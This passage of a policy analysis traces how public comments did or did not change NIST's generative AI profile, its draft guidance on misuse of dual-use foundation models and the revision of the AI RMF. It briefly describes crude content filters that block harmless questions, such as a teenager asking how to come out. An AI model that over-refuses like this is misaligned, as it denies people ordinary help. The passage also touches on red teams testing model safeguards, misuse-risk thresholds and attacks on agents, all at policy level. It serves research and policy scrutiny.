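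This could happen if a developer used only licensed newspapers and its model then handled regional dialects badly. But Garcia gave no measure of how often copyright worries make models more biased, and a developer could pay for more varied data. The many artists who wrote to NIST about training without consent would probably reject his description of the harm as almost purely economic. On this subject the consumer group was closer to AI developers than to artists. NIST did not adopt the warning about excessive caution, and in the final text it recommends removing intellectual property from training data "where appropriate".

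### Privacy

In February, EPIC urged NIST to make data minimisation central to AI risk management, according to EPIC's announcement of its comments. Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a task requires. In June, EPIC again named it as a technique that works across AI technologies.

A company training a customer-service model could delete names and addresses from old chats, or it could avoid keeping the chats at all. NIST mostly recommends precautions like the first. It advises organisations to check output for personal data, anonymise records and set policies for collecting and retaining data, but none of its recommended actions is to collect less. When it describes the privacy risks of training, NIST mentions the principles of transparency, consent and stating a purpose, but not data minimisation.

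NIST also suggests letting "human subjects" withdraw consent for the use of their data. Because this suggestion appears under evaluations involving human subjects, it most naturally covers people who take part in tests and may not help someone whose blog posts are in a training set.

The labels are unreliable for privacy too. NIST cut most of the actions under the framework's heading for privacy risk and tagged none of the remaining three as data privacy, although one is a test for leaks of personal information. NIST tagged 29 actions under other headings as data privacy, so it removed less privacy advice than the cuts under this heading suggest.

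Garcia's other privacy concern was content provenance. Records that show where an image came from may also identify the person who made it. For example, an employee who anonymously posts an AI-generated cartoon of her boss could lose her job if the file records her name and location. Garcia warned that the danger is greater when users don't know about the records or can't remove them. He asked NIST to state these risks and to repeat a warning from its own draft report on synthetic content, which said that none of the techniques was a comprehensive solution. EPIC also cautioned NIST about the limits of labels and watermarks.

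NIST did not copy the warning into the final text. The text does recommend documenting how provenance data affects privacy and reducing the risk of linking content to individuals, though some of this may have been in the draft. But it also recommends a "tamper-proof history" of each time someone generates, changes or shares content, and its appendix lists "discouraging anonymous use" among the tools organisations can adopt.

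### Sexual abuse imagery and filters

NIST is firmer on sexual abuse imagery. It recommends policies and mechanisms to prevent systems from generating child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images of adults, and filters to block such output. It also notes that fake intimate images disproportionately harm women and sexual minorities, and links this risk to fairness. Oduro later took a similar view, arguing that this kind of abuse is rooted in gender-based violence and can't be separated from discrimination.

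NIST reports that researchers found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in commonly used training datasets. But in the action that recommends removing material from training data, NIST names only weapons information and intellectual property. It may have thought it unnecessary to include abuse images because possessing them is already a crime.

The filters can cause the problem Subramonian described. If a teenager asks a chatbot how to come out to his parents, a crude filter may treat the question as sexual and block it. NIST recommends filters against "inappropriate" content without defining the word or warning about such mistakes. In a separate action, it tells organisations to review the filtering of training data as a possible source of bias. That review could reveal why a model has little information about gay teenagers, but it would not catch a filter that blocks their questions.

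### Stopping a harmful system

In 2021, Color of Change asked that companies suspend discriminatory systems. Neither Garcia nor EPIC's summary of its June comments repeats that request. But the final profile has eight actions on halting, deactivating or retiring a system, including the plan to halt development, which some frontier-safety groups could welcome.

NIST tagged the plan to halt with three risks (weapons, information security and information integrity) and most of the other seven with information security. It tagged none of the eight with harmful bias. A lender could still decide that discrimination is an "unacceptable negative risk" and switch off its loan system, but NIST does not suggest doing so.

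The omission may be an accident. NIST tagged about 27% of all actions with bias, so eight actions picked at random would have about an 8% chance of including none with that tag. The tags on the privacy actions also show that NIST assigned tags carelessly. But the omission is consistent with how NIST weakened its advice on unfairness in the AI RMF.

### Requests that different groups shared

Outside testing is the best example of a shared interest, since Color of Change, MIRI and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had all asked for outside scrutiny. NIST tagged its main action on independent evaluations with only two risks, weapons and harmful bias. It may have had both groups of critics in mind, although the wording does not show this.

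Groups that often disagree also shared other requests. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights organisation, argued in February that managing generative AI's risks should be part of general AI governance. EPIC made a similar request in June, and SIIA similarly objected to a separate list of risks. Like SIIA, the Center for American Progress (2024), a left-leaning think tank, wanted NIST to define the responsibilities of developers and deployers. It also wanted NIST to prioritise risks to elections.

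| Request | Civil-rights, consumer and similar groups | Others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the risks as part of general AI risk | EPIC; CDT | SIIA | Partly adopted |
| Deal with the limits of provenance tools | Garcia; EPIC | SIIA | Partly adopted |
| Get independent scrutiny | Color of Change (2021) | MIRI; Murray and colleagues | Partly adopted |
| Protect whistleblowers | Color of Change (2021) | UC Berkeley (2021); Murray and colleagues | Adopted, with conditions |
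| Minimise personal data | EPIC | Hugging Face | Not adopted |
| Separate the duties of developers and deployers | Center for American Progress | SIIA | Not adopted |
| Give more attention to elections | Center for American Progress | Murray and colleagues | Not adopted |

Four of these seven shared requests succeeded at least in part, as did four of the seven that Garcia made without known support from the other groups discussed here. The numbers are small, and the comparison favours Garcia because several of his requests were edits to a word or sentence, while the shared ones would have changed what companies do. Support from different kinds of groups may have helped, but there is no sign of a large effect.

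NIST had chosen incident disclosure as one of its four subjects before anyone saw the draft, so incident reporting is not clearly another shared success. NIST's appendix defines AI incidents to include violations of human rights, and gives systemic discrimination as an example of an incident that builds up over many cases. But the actions on what to report are again not tagged with bias.

### Why so few groups commented

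Civil-rights groups may have sent few submissions because voluntary guidance offers them little. A group with two policy staff may achieve more by working on a law that a court can enforce. The Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, and more than 60 other organisations asked the White House to make the non-binding principles in its AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies. The Urban Institute had pointed out in 2022 that the AI RMF was voluntary and asked for strong guidance on self-enforcement. Gains in voluntary text can also disappear quickly, as shown when the White House later ordered diversity language deleted from the framework.

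But civil-rights groups have commented on voluntary guidance in large numbers when the subject was closer to their work. FedScoop reported that 34 organisations, including the NAACP and the Southern Poverty Law Center, signed a letter with 12 recommendations on NIST's 2021 paper about bias. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2021) letter welcomed NIST's interest in discrimination. The *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021) was much more critical. It called NIST's emphasis on fixing algorithms "dangerously idealistic" and objected to the idea that technical safeguards alone could solve the problem.

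Some groups see the lack of binding rules as a reason to comment. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Civil Rights Standards Are Mandatory in a Federal AI Policy* (2026), which explained two comment letters to federal agencies, one of them to NIST, noted that Congress had not set a baseline for AI. The alliance and other groups had just commented on a much more technical document, according to the alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Garcia similarly argues that because companies already have to obey copyright law, NIST's advice can make more difference on risks that the law covers poorly.

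Turnout was probably low partly because the comment period was short and groups had other ways to reach NIST. The Center for American Progress and CDT commented in February but are not on the June list, and CDT had joined NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium by January. One submission can also represent dozens of groups, as the 34-organisation letter did. No group quoted here said it did not comment because the guidance was voluntary.

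### Requests and outcomes

| Request | Who asked | Outcome | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a legal review of training data | Garcia | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Cut the count of protected items in the data | Garcia | Adopted | Matching substance only, and weak |
| Describe reported infringement as "alleged" | Garcia | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Remove the wording that might imply payment for journalism | Garcia | Adopted | Matching substance only |
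| Replace "plagiarized" | Garcia | Not adopted | No trace |
| Warn against excessive caution about intellectual property | Garcia | Not adopted | No trace |
| Define "open source" | Garcia | Not adopted in the profile | No trace |
| Address the risks and limits of provenance tracking | Garcia; EPIC | Partly adopted | Matching substance only, and weak |
| Treat the risks as extensions of general AI risks | EPIC; CDT (February) | Partly adopted | Matching substance only, and weak |
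| Add a risk of data degradation | EPIC | Not adopted as a separate risk | No trace |
| Make data minimisation central | EPIC (February) | Not adopted | No trace |
| Involve affected communities | Data & Society (February) | Partly adopted | Matching substance only, and weak |
| Incorporate the AI Bill of Rights | Center for American Progress (February) | Not adopted in the suggested actions | No trace |
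| Define the duties of developers and deployers | Center for American Progress (February) | Not adopted | No trace |

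## The two drafts of the guidance on misuse of foundation models

NIST explained more about how comments changed the misuse guidance than it did for either of the other two documents. When it released a second draft in January 2025, it credited feedback on the first and listed five main updates. It has not published a final version, so nobody can yet tell whether comments on the second draft had any effect.

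### What the guidance covers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote both drafts. They cover deliberate misuse of a model to do harm, such as attacking computer networks, developing weapons, or making sexual images of real people without their consent, but not accidents.

The guidance applies to "dual-use" foundation models, a term from the 2023 executive order. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in many contexts. It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

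The condition about serious risk is hard to apply. In *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of the required size, but thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. They asked NIST to name some models that qualify and some that don't. All five work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but wrote in their own names. NIST kept the definition as it was.

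Both drafts have seven objectives. In the second draft, a developer should identify how people might misuse a model, plan for this, protect the model from unauthorised access if necessary, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how it manages the risk. Each objective has several practices, and each practice has recommendations and examples of documents that could show what the developer did. For instance, one practice under the measurement objective is to have a red team try to get past the model's safeguards. One recommendation is to give the team at least as much information as an attacker would have. The developer can document the team's expertise, time and results.

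### What NIST said it had changed

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced that the second draft had improvements "to improve usability and incorporate thoughtful feedback" from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The five updates were:

- an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk
- two appendices that apply the guidance to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks
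- more emphasis on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what already exists
- changes to make the guidance more useful to developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download
- more advice for other organisations in the AI supply chain

NIST acknowledged the influence of comments more clearly in the misuse guidance than in the other two documents. It thanked commenters on the AI RMF only in general terms, and it gave no list of reasons for its changes to the generative AI profile. Even in the misuse guidance, it named no commenters and did not say which updates came from feedback and which were its own ideas for making the document easier to use.

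The official Federal Register notice, as republished on the site FR Tracker, attributes some changes to the earlier comments but mentions the two new subject appendices separately, which suggests that the appendices had a different origin. In October 2024, between the two drafts, a presidential memorandum on national security directed the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance on managing the risks of these models. NIST cites that memorandum in the second draft, so the White House may have influenced the appendices more than commenters did.

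NIST's list of updates also leaves out several changes that matter to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | "Identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" | "Map anticipated model capabilities to appropriate risk mitigations" | Less explicit about when to stop |
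| Comparison with existing tools | Compare the model with "alternative resources" available to an attacker | Assess "marginal risk" relative to those alternatives | Clearer, and now part of the scope |
| Effort in tests | Test systems "reasonably optimized" for the task | "Maximize model performance" on the task | Stronger |
| Who tests the safeguards | "Rely on red teams comprised of external experts" | Consider independence along with other factors | Weaker |
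| Release when the risk is too high | "modified, delayed, or canceled" | "modified or delayed" | Weaker |
| Development when safeguards are inadequate | Perhaps "not develop the model at all" | Perhaps delay development | Weaker |
| Who learns how the developer manages risk | Independent recipients who can hold it to account | Other developers, deployers and others, "as appropriate" | Weaker |

### Measuring risk against existing tools

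Advocates of open models often argue that a model should count as dangerous only if it helps an attacker more than a search engine or an existing model would. NIST had accepted much of this argument before the comment period. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with other models and digital tools, and cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. In the second draft, NIST calls this "marginal risk" and states that the whole document applies to it. NIST's announcement accurately calls this change a clarification.

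NIST includes existing models in the baseline and doesn't explain how to deal with small increases in risk that add up over many releases. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 would-be attackers succeed without AI, and each new model raises the number by one. After ten releases the number has doubled to 20, but every developer can truthfully report that its own model added only one in 1,000. Without any baseline, however, a developer could get the blame for help that attackers already had, and might withhold a useful model for no gain in safety.

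NIST also changed its advice on releasing model weights. In July it wrote that developers should take steps such as releasing weights "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". In January it removed that sentence and added advice on releasing a model in stages, for example by offering it as an online service before making the weights available. It still warns that developers have few ways to withdraw weights once they are public.

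The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, commented in September 2024 and later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. This claim is consistent with NIST's statement that it revised the guidance with open models in mind. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) also commented on the first draft and praised NIST for addressing misuse.

Schuett and colleagues also wanted separate treatment for open models, but partly so that the guidance on them would be stricter. They valued open models for research and outside oversight, but proposed that developers not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. NIST did not adopt this proposal.

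### Thresholds and tests

The first draft told developers to define a risk threshold for each way someone might misuse a model. A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its severity, for example a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Schuett and colleagues thought nobody could estimate such risks reliably enough to base a release decision on them. They wanted developers to rely more on capability thresholds, which are easier to test. For example, a developer might decide in advance to put certain safeguards in place before releasing any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Some leading developers' safety policies already worked this way.

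In its new practice, NIST connects capabilities to safeguards, as the researchers wanted, but doesn't tell developers to set a level in advance. NIST also dropped the instruction to set risk thresholds, which the researchers had wanted to keep for a more limited purpose. Developers still have to consider their "risk tolerances", but a company could follow the new practice without writing down what result would stop a release. In the generative AI profile, NIST similarly removed a passage on misalignment that commenters had wanted to improve.

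The researchers also proposed that developers of the most capable models write a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are common in nuclear energy and aviation. NIST now wants developers to explain why their planned safeguards are adequate, which would be one part of a safety case, but it did not adopt the rest.

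They suggested 17 edits to particular passages, and NIST copied none of them in full. In the profile, by contrast, NIST used two of MIRI's sentences almost unchanged. The closest match here is a small edit to the practice on planning, where they asked NIST to mention physical security and NIST added "physical security". They had taken the idea from a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries, so NIST may have found it there.

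The researchers also asked NIST to align the guidance with that code and with the commitments AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul. NIST now suggests that developers consider both when they write transparency reports, a much narrower use than the researchers asked for.

Frontier-safety groups had more reason to be pleased with the guidance on testing. NIST now recommends testing models during training as well as afterwards, and advises testers to get the best performance they can from a model. MIRI had raised the latter subject in its comments on the profile. The new appendix on measurement also covers uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with a model's help. Schuett and colleagues had recommended uplift studies as a way to check risk estimates, but these studies were already well known, so NIST may not have got the idea from a comment.

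In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy also welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, including more detail on the stage of a model's life at which each step belongs. NIST had added a diagram that matches the seven objectives to those stages.

### Spreading duties along the supply chain

In the first draft, NIST focused on a model's original developer and gave other organisations only a few sentences. The second draft has a new section on eight groups, including app stores, auditors, government agencies, the public and companies that rent out computing power. For example, a company that adapts someone else's model can start from the developer's information and manage the risks of its own product.

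SIIA had asked for the profile to divide duties between developers and deployers, but the profile did not do so. The new section comes closer, but it mostly describes what the other groups "can" do, and nearly all the detailed recommendations are still for the original developer.

Commenters outside industry also wanted this. Schuett and colleagues asked NIST to encourage downstream developers to use the guidance. They also asked it to address providers of computing power, which they thought should protect model weights from theft. The new section includes both points. NIST left out their suggestion that these providers verify the identity of customers who train large models. NIST acknowledges the general change by listing the supply chain among its updates, but several commenters with different motives probably deserve credit for it.

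SIIA also thought NIST had underestimated in the first draft how hard misuse risk is to measure, and it wanted NIST to label practices that lacked technical guidance "aspirational". NIST had already described all seven objectives as aspirational in July. In January it changed the word to "target", but added a footnote explaining that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science, which gave SIIA part of what it wanted.

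SIIA also objected that NIST treated all dual-use models alike. NIST now lets developers apply the practices in proportion to the risk, and adds that implementation may depend on a developer's "size and resources". Schuett and colleagues had wanted effort to depend on a model's capability, using training compute as an imperfect guide. The difference is important because a developer's size may not reflect how capable or harmful its models are.

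The Frontier Model Forum (2024), commenting for its member companies, called the first draft an important step towards preventing misuse. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to address systems in which several AI agents interact and misuse can spread from one to another. Schuett and colleagues also wanted advice on monitoring agents. NIST did not add any to its practices on monitoring. This omission matters more now that companies run agents in large teams.

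### Changes that suited neither safety nor civil-rights groups

None of the requests described above explains why NIST removed the option to cancel a release. Schuett and colleagues even kept the word "canceled" in their suggested rewrite of that passage. NIST did keep some advice on halting development: if a developer learns that outsiders are more likely to gain access to a model it needs to keep confidential, it should adjust or halt development until it has dealt with the problem.

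The loss of independent scrutiny is also hard to attribute to a particular comment. In July, NIST wanted the people who receive information about a company's practices to be independent and free to disclose deficiencies publicly. In January, it removed this and presented information sharing as a way to advance the science of AI safety. Companies had an obvious interest in that change, but this is not evidence that one of them requested it.

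NIST excluded discrimination from the guidance from the start, so civil-rights groups had little to gain from it. The first draft named bias and discrimination among the "other important risks" that organisations should manage, but the second refers only to additional risks. NIST also removed sexual abuse imagery from the examples in the practice on identifying threats, though not from the introduction, and neither of the two subject appendices covers such imagery. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), which works on civil rights and civil liberties, still sent comments on the second draft.

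### Requests and outcomes

Outcomes refer to the main text of the second draft.

| Request | Who asked | Outcome | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify marginal risk | Commenters NIST did not name | Adopted | Acknowledged by NIST, but only as part of a list |
| Make the guidance more useful for open models | Commenters NIST did not name | Adopted | Acknowledged by NIST, but only as part of a list |
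| Cover downstream developers and providers of computing power | Schuett and colleagues | Adopted in part | Acknowledged by NIST as a general change; matching substance for this request |
| Use capability thresholds | Schuett and colleagues | Partly adopted, without levels set in advance | Matching substance only |
| Write safety cases for the most capable models | Schuett and colleagues | Not adopted, apart from one element | Matching substance only, and weak |
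| Mention physical security | Schuett and colleagues | Adopted | Matching wording, but a common phrase |
| Align with the Seoul commitments and the G7 code | Schuett and colleagues | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Expect more from developers of more capable models | Schuett and colleagues | Partly adopted | Matching substance only, and weak |
| Report near misses | Schuett and colleagues | Not adopted | No trace |
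| Address AI agents | Schuett and colleagues; Center for Data Innovation | Not adopted | No trace |
| Label unproven practices "aspirational" | SIIA | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Allow for differences between models | SIIA | Partly adopted | Matching substance only |
| Give more detail on timing | Center for AI Policy | Adopted, by the Center's own account | Matching substance only |

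### Still a draft

NIST released the second draft five days before President Trump took office and rescinded the executive order behind it. The comment period continued under the new administration. Comments submitted in March 2025 included the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

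NIST almost certainly did not finish the guidance in 2025. In early December 2026, the second draft was still the only item about the guidance on NIST's news list for the institute and its successors. The list includes two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, so a final version would very probably be there too. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST referred to the document as "Draft NIST AI 800-1" when it planned a set of security controls for AI systems. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guidance as an active project as of August 2025 but mentions only the two drafts.

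The institute that wrote the guidance has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the order to rename AI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes that order at NASA.

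NIST has not explained why the draft stalled. Its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) still lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it evaluates, so NIST probably has not lost interest in the subject. But the centre's other priorities have changed. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of AI at home, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries.

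The centre has also turned to narrower guidance on testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on one such draft until 31 March 2026, and a draft on measuring how far AI helps its users followed later that year. These documents may keep some of the misuse guidance's advice on measurement, but the January 2025 draft is still NIST's only advice on when to delay a release.

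## The White House order to delete subjects from the framework, 2025 to 2026

NIST has not explained why the misuse guidance stalled, but the White House gave a reason when it told NIST to change the AI RMF. On 23 July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 policies to speed up the development and use of AI. In it, the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the text.

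Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) refers to efforts to bring under-represented groups into organisations and treat them fairly. The White House put the instruction under a heading about free speech and American values. It wanted developers to build AI with free expression in mind and the systems the government buys to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

The plan gives the White House a second way to change NIST's guidance. It directs OMB to work with all agencies to find guidance documents that "unnecessarily hinder" AI and revise or repeal them. That standard is much vaguer than a list of three subjects, and a company that dislikes one of NIST's recommendations could cite it.

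### What the instruction would remove

Version 1.0 barely covers misinformation. Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in the executive summary or in NIST's discussions of risk, safety, security and accountability. The framework has much more about diversity and equity, and some general passages about the environment.

| Subject | What version 1.0 contains | Would the deletion affect it? |
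|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No discussion of it in the chapters on risk and audience | Little or nothing to delete there |
| DEI | A category under govern that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility | Almost certainly |
| DEI | The ideal of "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams" | Probably, at least in part |
| DEI | "Equity" in a list of values to balance, along with civil liberties and the economy | Probably |
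| DEI | A warning that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" | Unclear |
| Climate change | The "energy and environmental implications" of heavy computing | Only on a broad reading |
| Climate change | A subcategory under measure on the environmental impact of training and managing models | Only on a broad reading |
| Climate change | Sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI | Only on a broad reading |
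| Climate change | The environment as something a safe system must not endanger | Only on a very broad reading |

NIST's staff would have to make a judgement about nearly every row. For example, "diverse" often refers to professions. A hospital that wants a diverse team to check its discharge letters might choose a doctor, a nurse and a software engineer. Deleting only "demographically" would keep the advice to use a diverse team, but deleting every sentence containing "diverse" would deprive the hospital of useful advice that has nothing to do with race or sex.

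The last row has a different problem because NIST's definition of safety, which mentions the environment, is quoted from an international standard. To remove that mention, NIST would have to misquote the standard or find another definition.

The White House did not mention fairness, bias or discrimination. It could not have removed fairness or bias from the framework by itself, because Congress passed a law in 2020 that required NIST to define both. "Fair, with harmful bias managed" should therefore survive as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, but NIST could still cut much of its explanation to organisations of what fairness involves.

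The instruction would matter more if it also covered the generative AI profile, whose 12 risks include environmental impacts, harmful bias and information integrity, to which false information is central. But the White House named only the AI RMF, and NIST describes its task as revising version 1.0. If the instruction covers only that document, it doesn't fit well with the White House's main justification, free speech. Misinformation is the subject most closely connected with speech, but most of the text NIST would delete is about who works on AI and whom AI treats unfairly.

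### Who wanted the deletions

The White House took public comments before it wrote the AI Action Plan. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that academics, civil-society groups and companies all responded. The instruction to NIST does not credit any of them.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed orders to end federal DEI programmes, to stop agencies from suppressing speech in the name of fighting misinformation, and to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. The White House was therefore targeting all three subjects before it asked the public about AI. Its staff most likely applied an existing list to NIST's framework, although a commenter may have suggested applying it there.

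A submission from early 2025 that asked NIST to delete these three subjects from the AI RMF would be strong evidence for the second possibility, because the combination is distinctive. A complaint that chatbots are "woke" would be much weaker evidence, because someone who made it wanted AI systems to behave differently. The White House addressed that in a separate action, which limits federal contracts for large language models to developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". The requests that right-wing groups sent to NIST in early 2024 are also weak evidence, because the groups urged it not to carry out President Biden's executive order at all, rather than to delete particular passages.

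Praise for the plan is also poor evidence of support for the deletions. Andrews quotes the US Chamber of Commerce calling the plan "forward-thinking", but the Chamber was praising its approach to state laws, building permits, energy and diplomacy. BSA liked its policies on workforce training and data, and was glad that NIST would keep its role in setting standards. Neither quoted statement mentions the deletions. In 2021, the Chamber had told NIST to concentrate on concrete harms, giving unlawful discrimination as its example.

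Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said there was "no reason to weaken" the framework by removing references to real risks. Jain also objected to the wider effort to make AI truthful by government order, saying the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". Shortly before the plan came out, dozens of privacy and AI safety groups signed the People's AI Action Plan, a joint statement urging the White House to put social and environmental needs ahead of the technology industry's wishes. The National Fair Housing Alliance had also asked the White House in 2025 for guidelines that included fairness metrics.

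There is good evidence that some groups opposed the deletions or wanted nearly the opposite, but no good evidence that any commenter asked for them.

### Where the revision stands

NIST accepted the instruction. An undated notice on its AI Resource Center website repeats the three subjects and adds, "A revised version is in progress." NIST's main page for the framework has a similar line. Neither page mentions a draft or a comment period.

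The best dated evidence is a presentation that NIST staff gave on their AI work on 27 March 2026 to the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an outside board that advises the agency. In the slides, NIST counted more than 25 actions in the plan that named it, including the revision of the AI RMF. On a slide headed "Looking Ahead", it listed the revised framework, without a date, among resources meant to "advance Administration priorities in high-priority domains".

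That description suggests that NIST may be planning more than deletions. By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction, NIST had apparently published neither a draft nor a revised text, although it had produced all of version 1.0 in only 18 months. A larger revision would help explain the delay, because removing a few dozen words should not take long. Alternatively, NIST's staff may have put the revision behind the other actions on their list.

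When NIST publishes the new text, the version number will show how important it considers the changes. Under the rules in version 1.0, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one would start a new generation. NIST also promised to record each change, with a date and description, in a version control table. If it does, the table will give some account of the deletions, although a description as short as "updated terminology" would satisfy the promise.

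NIST expects to hold a public review of the framework by 2028, but it never said that every revision would go through one. It could therefore publish version 1.1 without asking for public comments and still hold the review later.

The revision may also have legal effects. If a state law or contract refers to the latest version of the AI RMF, what it recommends will change as soon as NIST publishes a new version. If it refers to version 1.0 by number, the deleted passages will still apply.

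### "Super intelligence" and the new document numbers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump gave NIST another reason to rewrite its documents. An executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and "AI" with "SI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order covers websites, reports, policy documents and official letters, but not statutes (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

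The new term has the same meaning as the old one. Trump's order uses the existing definition of AI in federal law, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that predicts which patients will miss an appointment is therefore SI in a federal report. Most AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that is smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field. MIRI worries about systems of that kind, but they are not what NIST means by "SI systems".

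The definition may not last, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). That period ended on 28 November. Congress would still have to change the wording of the 2020 Act, and Representative Ted Lieu, whose bill would make agencies use the AI RMF, expects Congress to keep saying "artificial intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using that term.

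Federal agencies use both terms. Giella found "AI" four times on a State Department page about the department's main "Super Intelligence" project. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a topic page that the agency last updated, under its new title, the day after the order. It still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". If NIST applies the order to the revised framework, the new version may have a different name, so readers may need to search for both terms to find it.

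The centre that wrote the misuse guidance has become CAISSI, and some publication numbers have also changed. NIST used to publish much of its AI guidance in the "NIST AI" series, including the framework (AI 100-1) and the profile (AI 600-1). Two drafts from November 2026 are in a new series, Special Publication (SP) 2400. NIST's taxonomy of attacks was AI 100-2 in its previous edition and is SP 2400-102 in the new one.

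This conversion is unreliable. SP 2400-801 is a new draft, not a renumbered version of AI 800-1, the misuse guidance. It covers a narrower subject, how to evaluate uplift, meaning how far AI helps its users. Readers could easily mistake it for the long-awaited final version of the misuse guidance.

### What NIST has asked the public about

NIST has continued to ask for comments on other documents while it revises the framework.

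| Document | Number | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity profile for AI, preliminary draft | IR 8596 | 30 January 2026 |
| Automated benchmark evaluations, draft | AI 800-2 | 31 March 2026 |
| Critical-infrastructure profile, concept note | None | No deadline |
| Public documentation for AI, "zero draft" | None | 16 September 2026 |
| Custom evaluations of AI systems, draft | AI 200-2 | 6 October 2026 |
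| Taxonomy of attacks, draft | SP 2400-102 | 18 December 2026 |
| Evaluating uplift, draft | SP 2400-801 | 22 February 2027 |

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's cybersecurity framework to AI, covering both the protection of AI systems and their use in attack and defence. NIST's draft on custom evaluations sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

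A zero draft is a text that NIST writes with public input and then hands to the private organisations that set technical standards. A comment that changes the zero draft on documentation could therefore end up in a formal standard, which companies may take more seriously than NIST's own advice. NIST said its next revision of that draft might be the last.

The profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, is the closest successor to the generative AI profile. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out the profile's aims in two pages. NIST wants to guide the operators of these systems towards suitable precautions and help them tell suppliers what they need. Examples in the note include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, robots with backup safety systems, and software that keeps data centres running in an emergency without overloading the local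 grid.

The profile will use the characteristics of trustworthy AI from the AI RMF, which NIST is revising at the same time. Sheh and Stanley discuss security, reliability and explainability but don't mention fairness or bias, which matter in infrastructure too. If a utility uses AI to decide which neighbourhoods lose power first in a shortage, residents may want to know whether it treats poor areas worse. A civil-rights group that wants the profile to cover such cases would be wise to raise them before NIST writes a draft.

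There is no deadline for doing so. People can join what NIST calls a community of interest, which has a mailing list and will have a channel on the messaging service Slack. NIST's *Concept Note*, the web page for the project, describes the channel as a place for informal discussion and "real time feedback". This makes it easier to take part, because nobody has to write a formal submission, but it will be harder to trace who influenced the profile unless NIST publishes the messages.

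The taxonomy of attacks is more technical and concentrates on attacks against agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. NIST (2026) released the draft on 9 November and gave the public 39 days to comment. Hamin (2026) writes in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the taxonomy and its glossary should give other standards and guides a common language. A commenter who changes a definition here may therefore change several later documents, including some that never go out for comment.

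NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the draft on uplift, which has the longest comment period, 90 days from 24 November. NIST had already covered uplift studies in an appendix to the misuse guidance. Frontier-safety groups can still comment on how to measure misuse risk, but the guidance on what a developer should do about a bad result remains unfinished.

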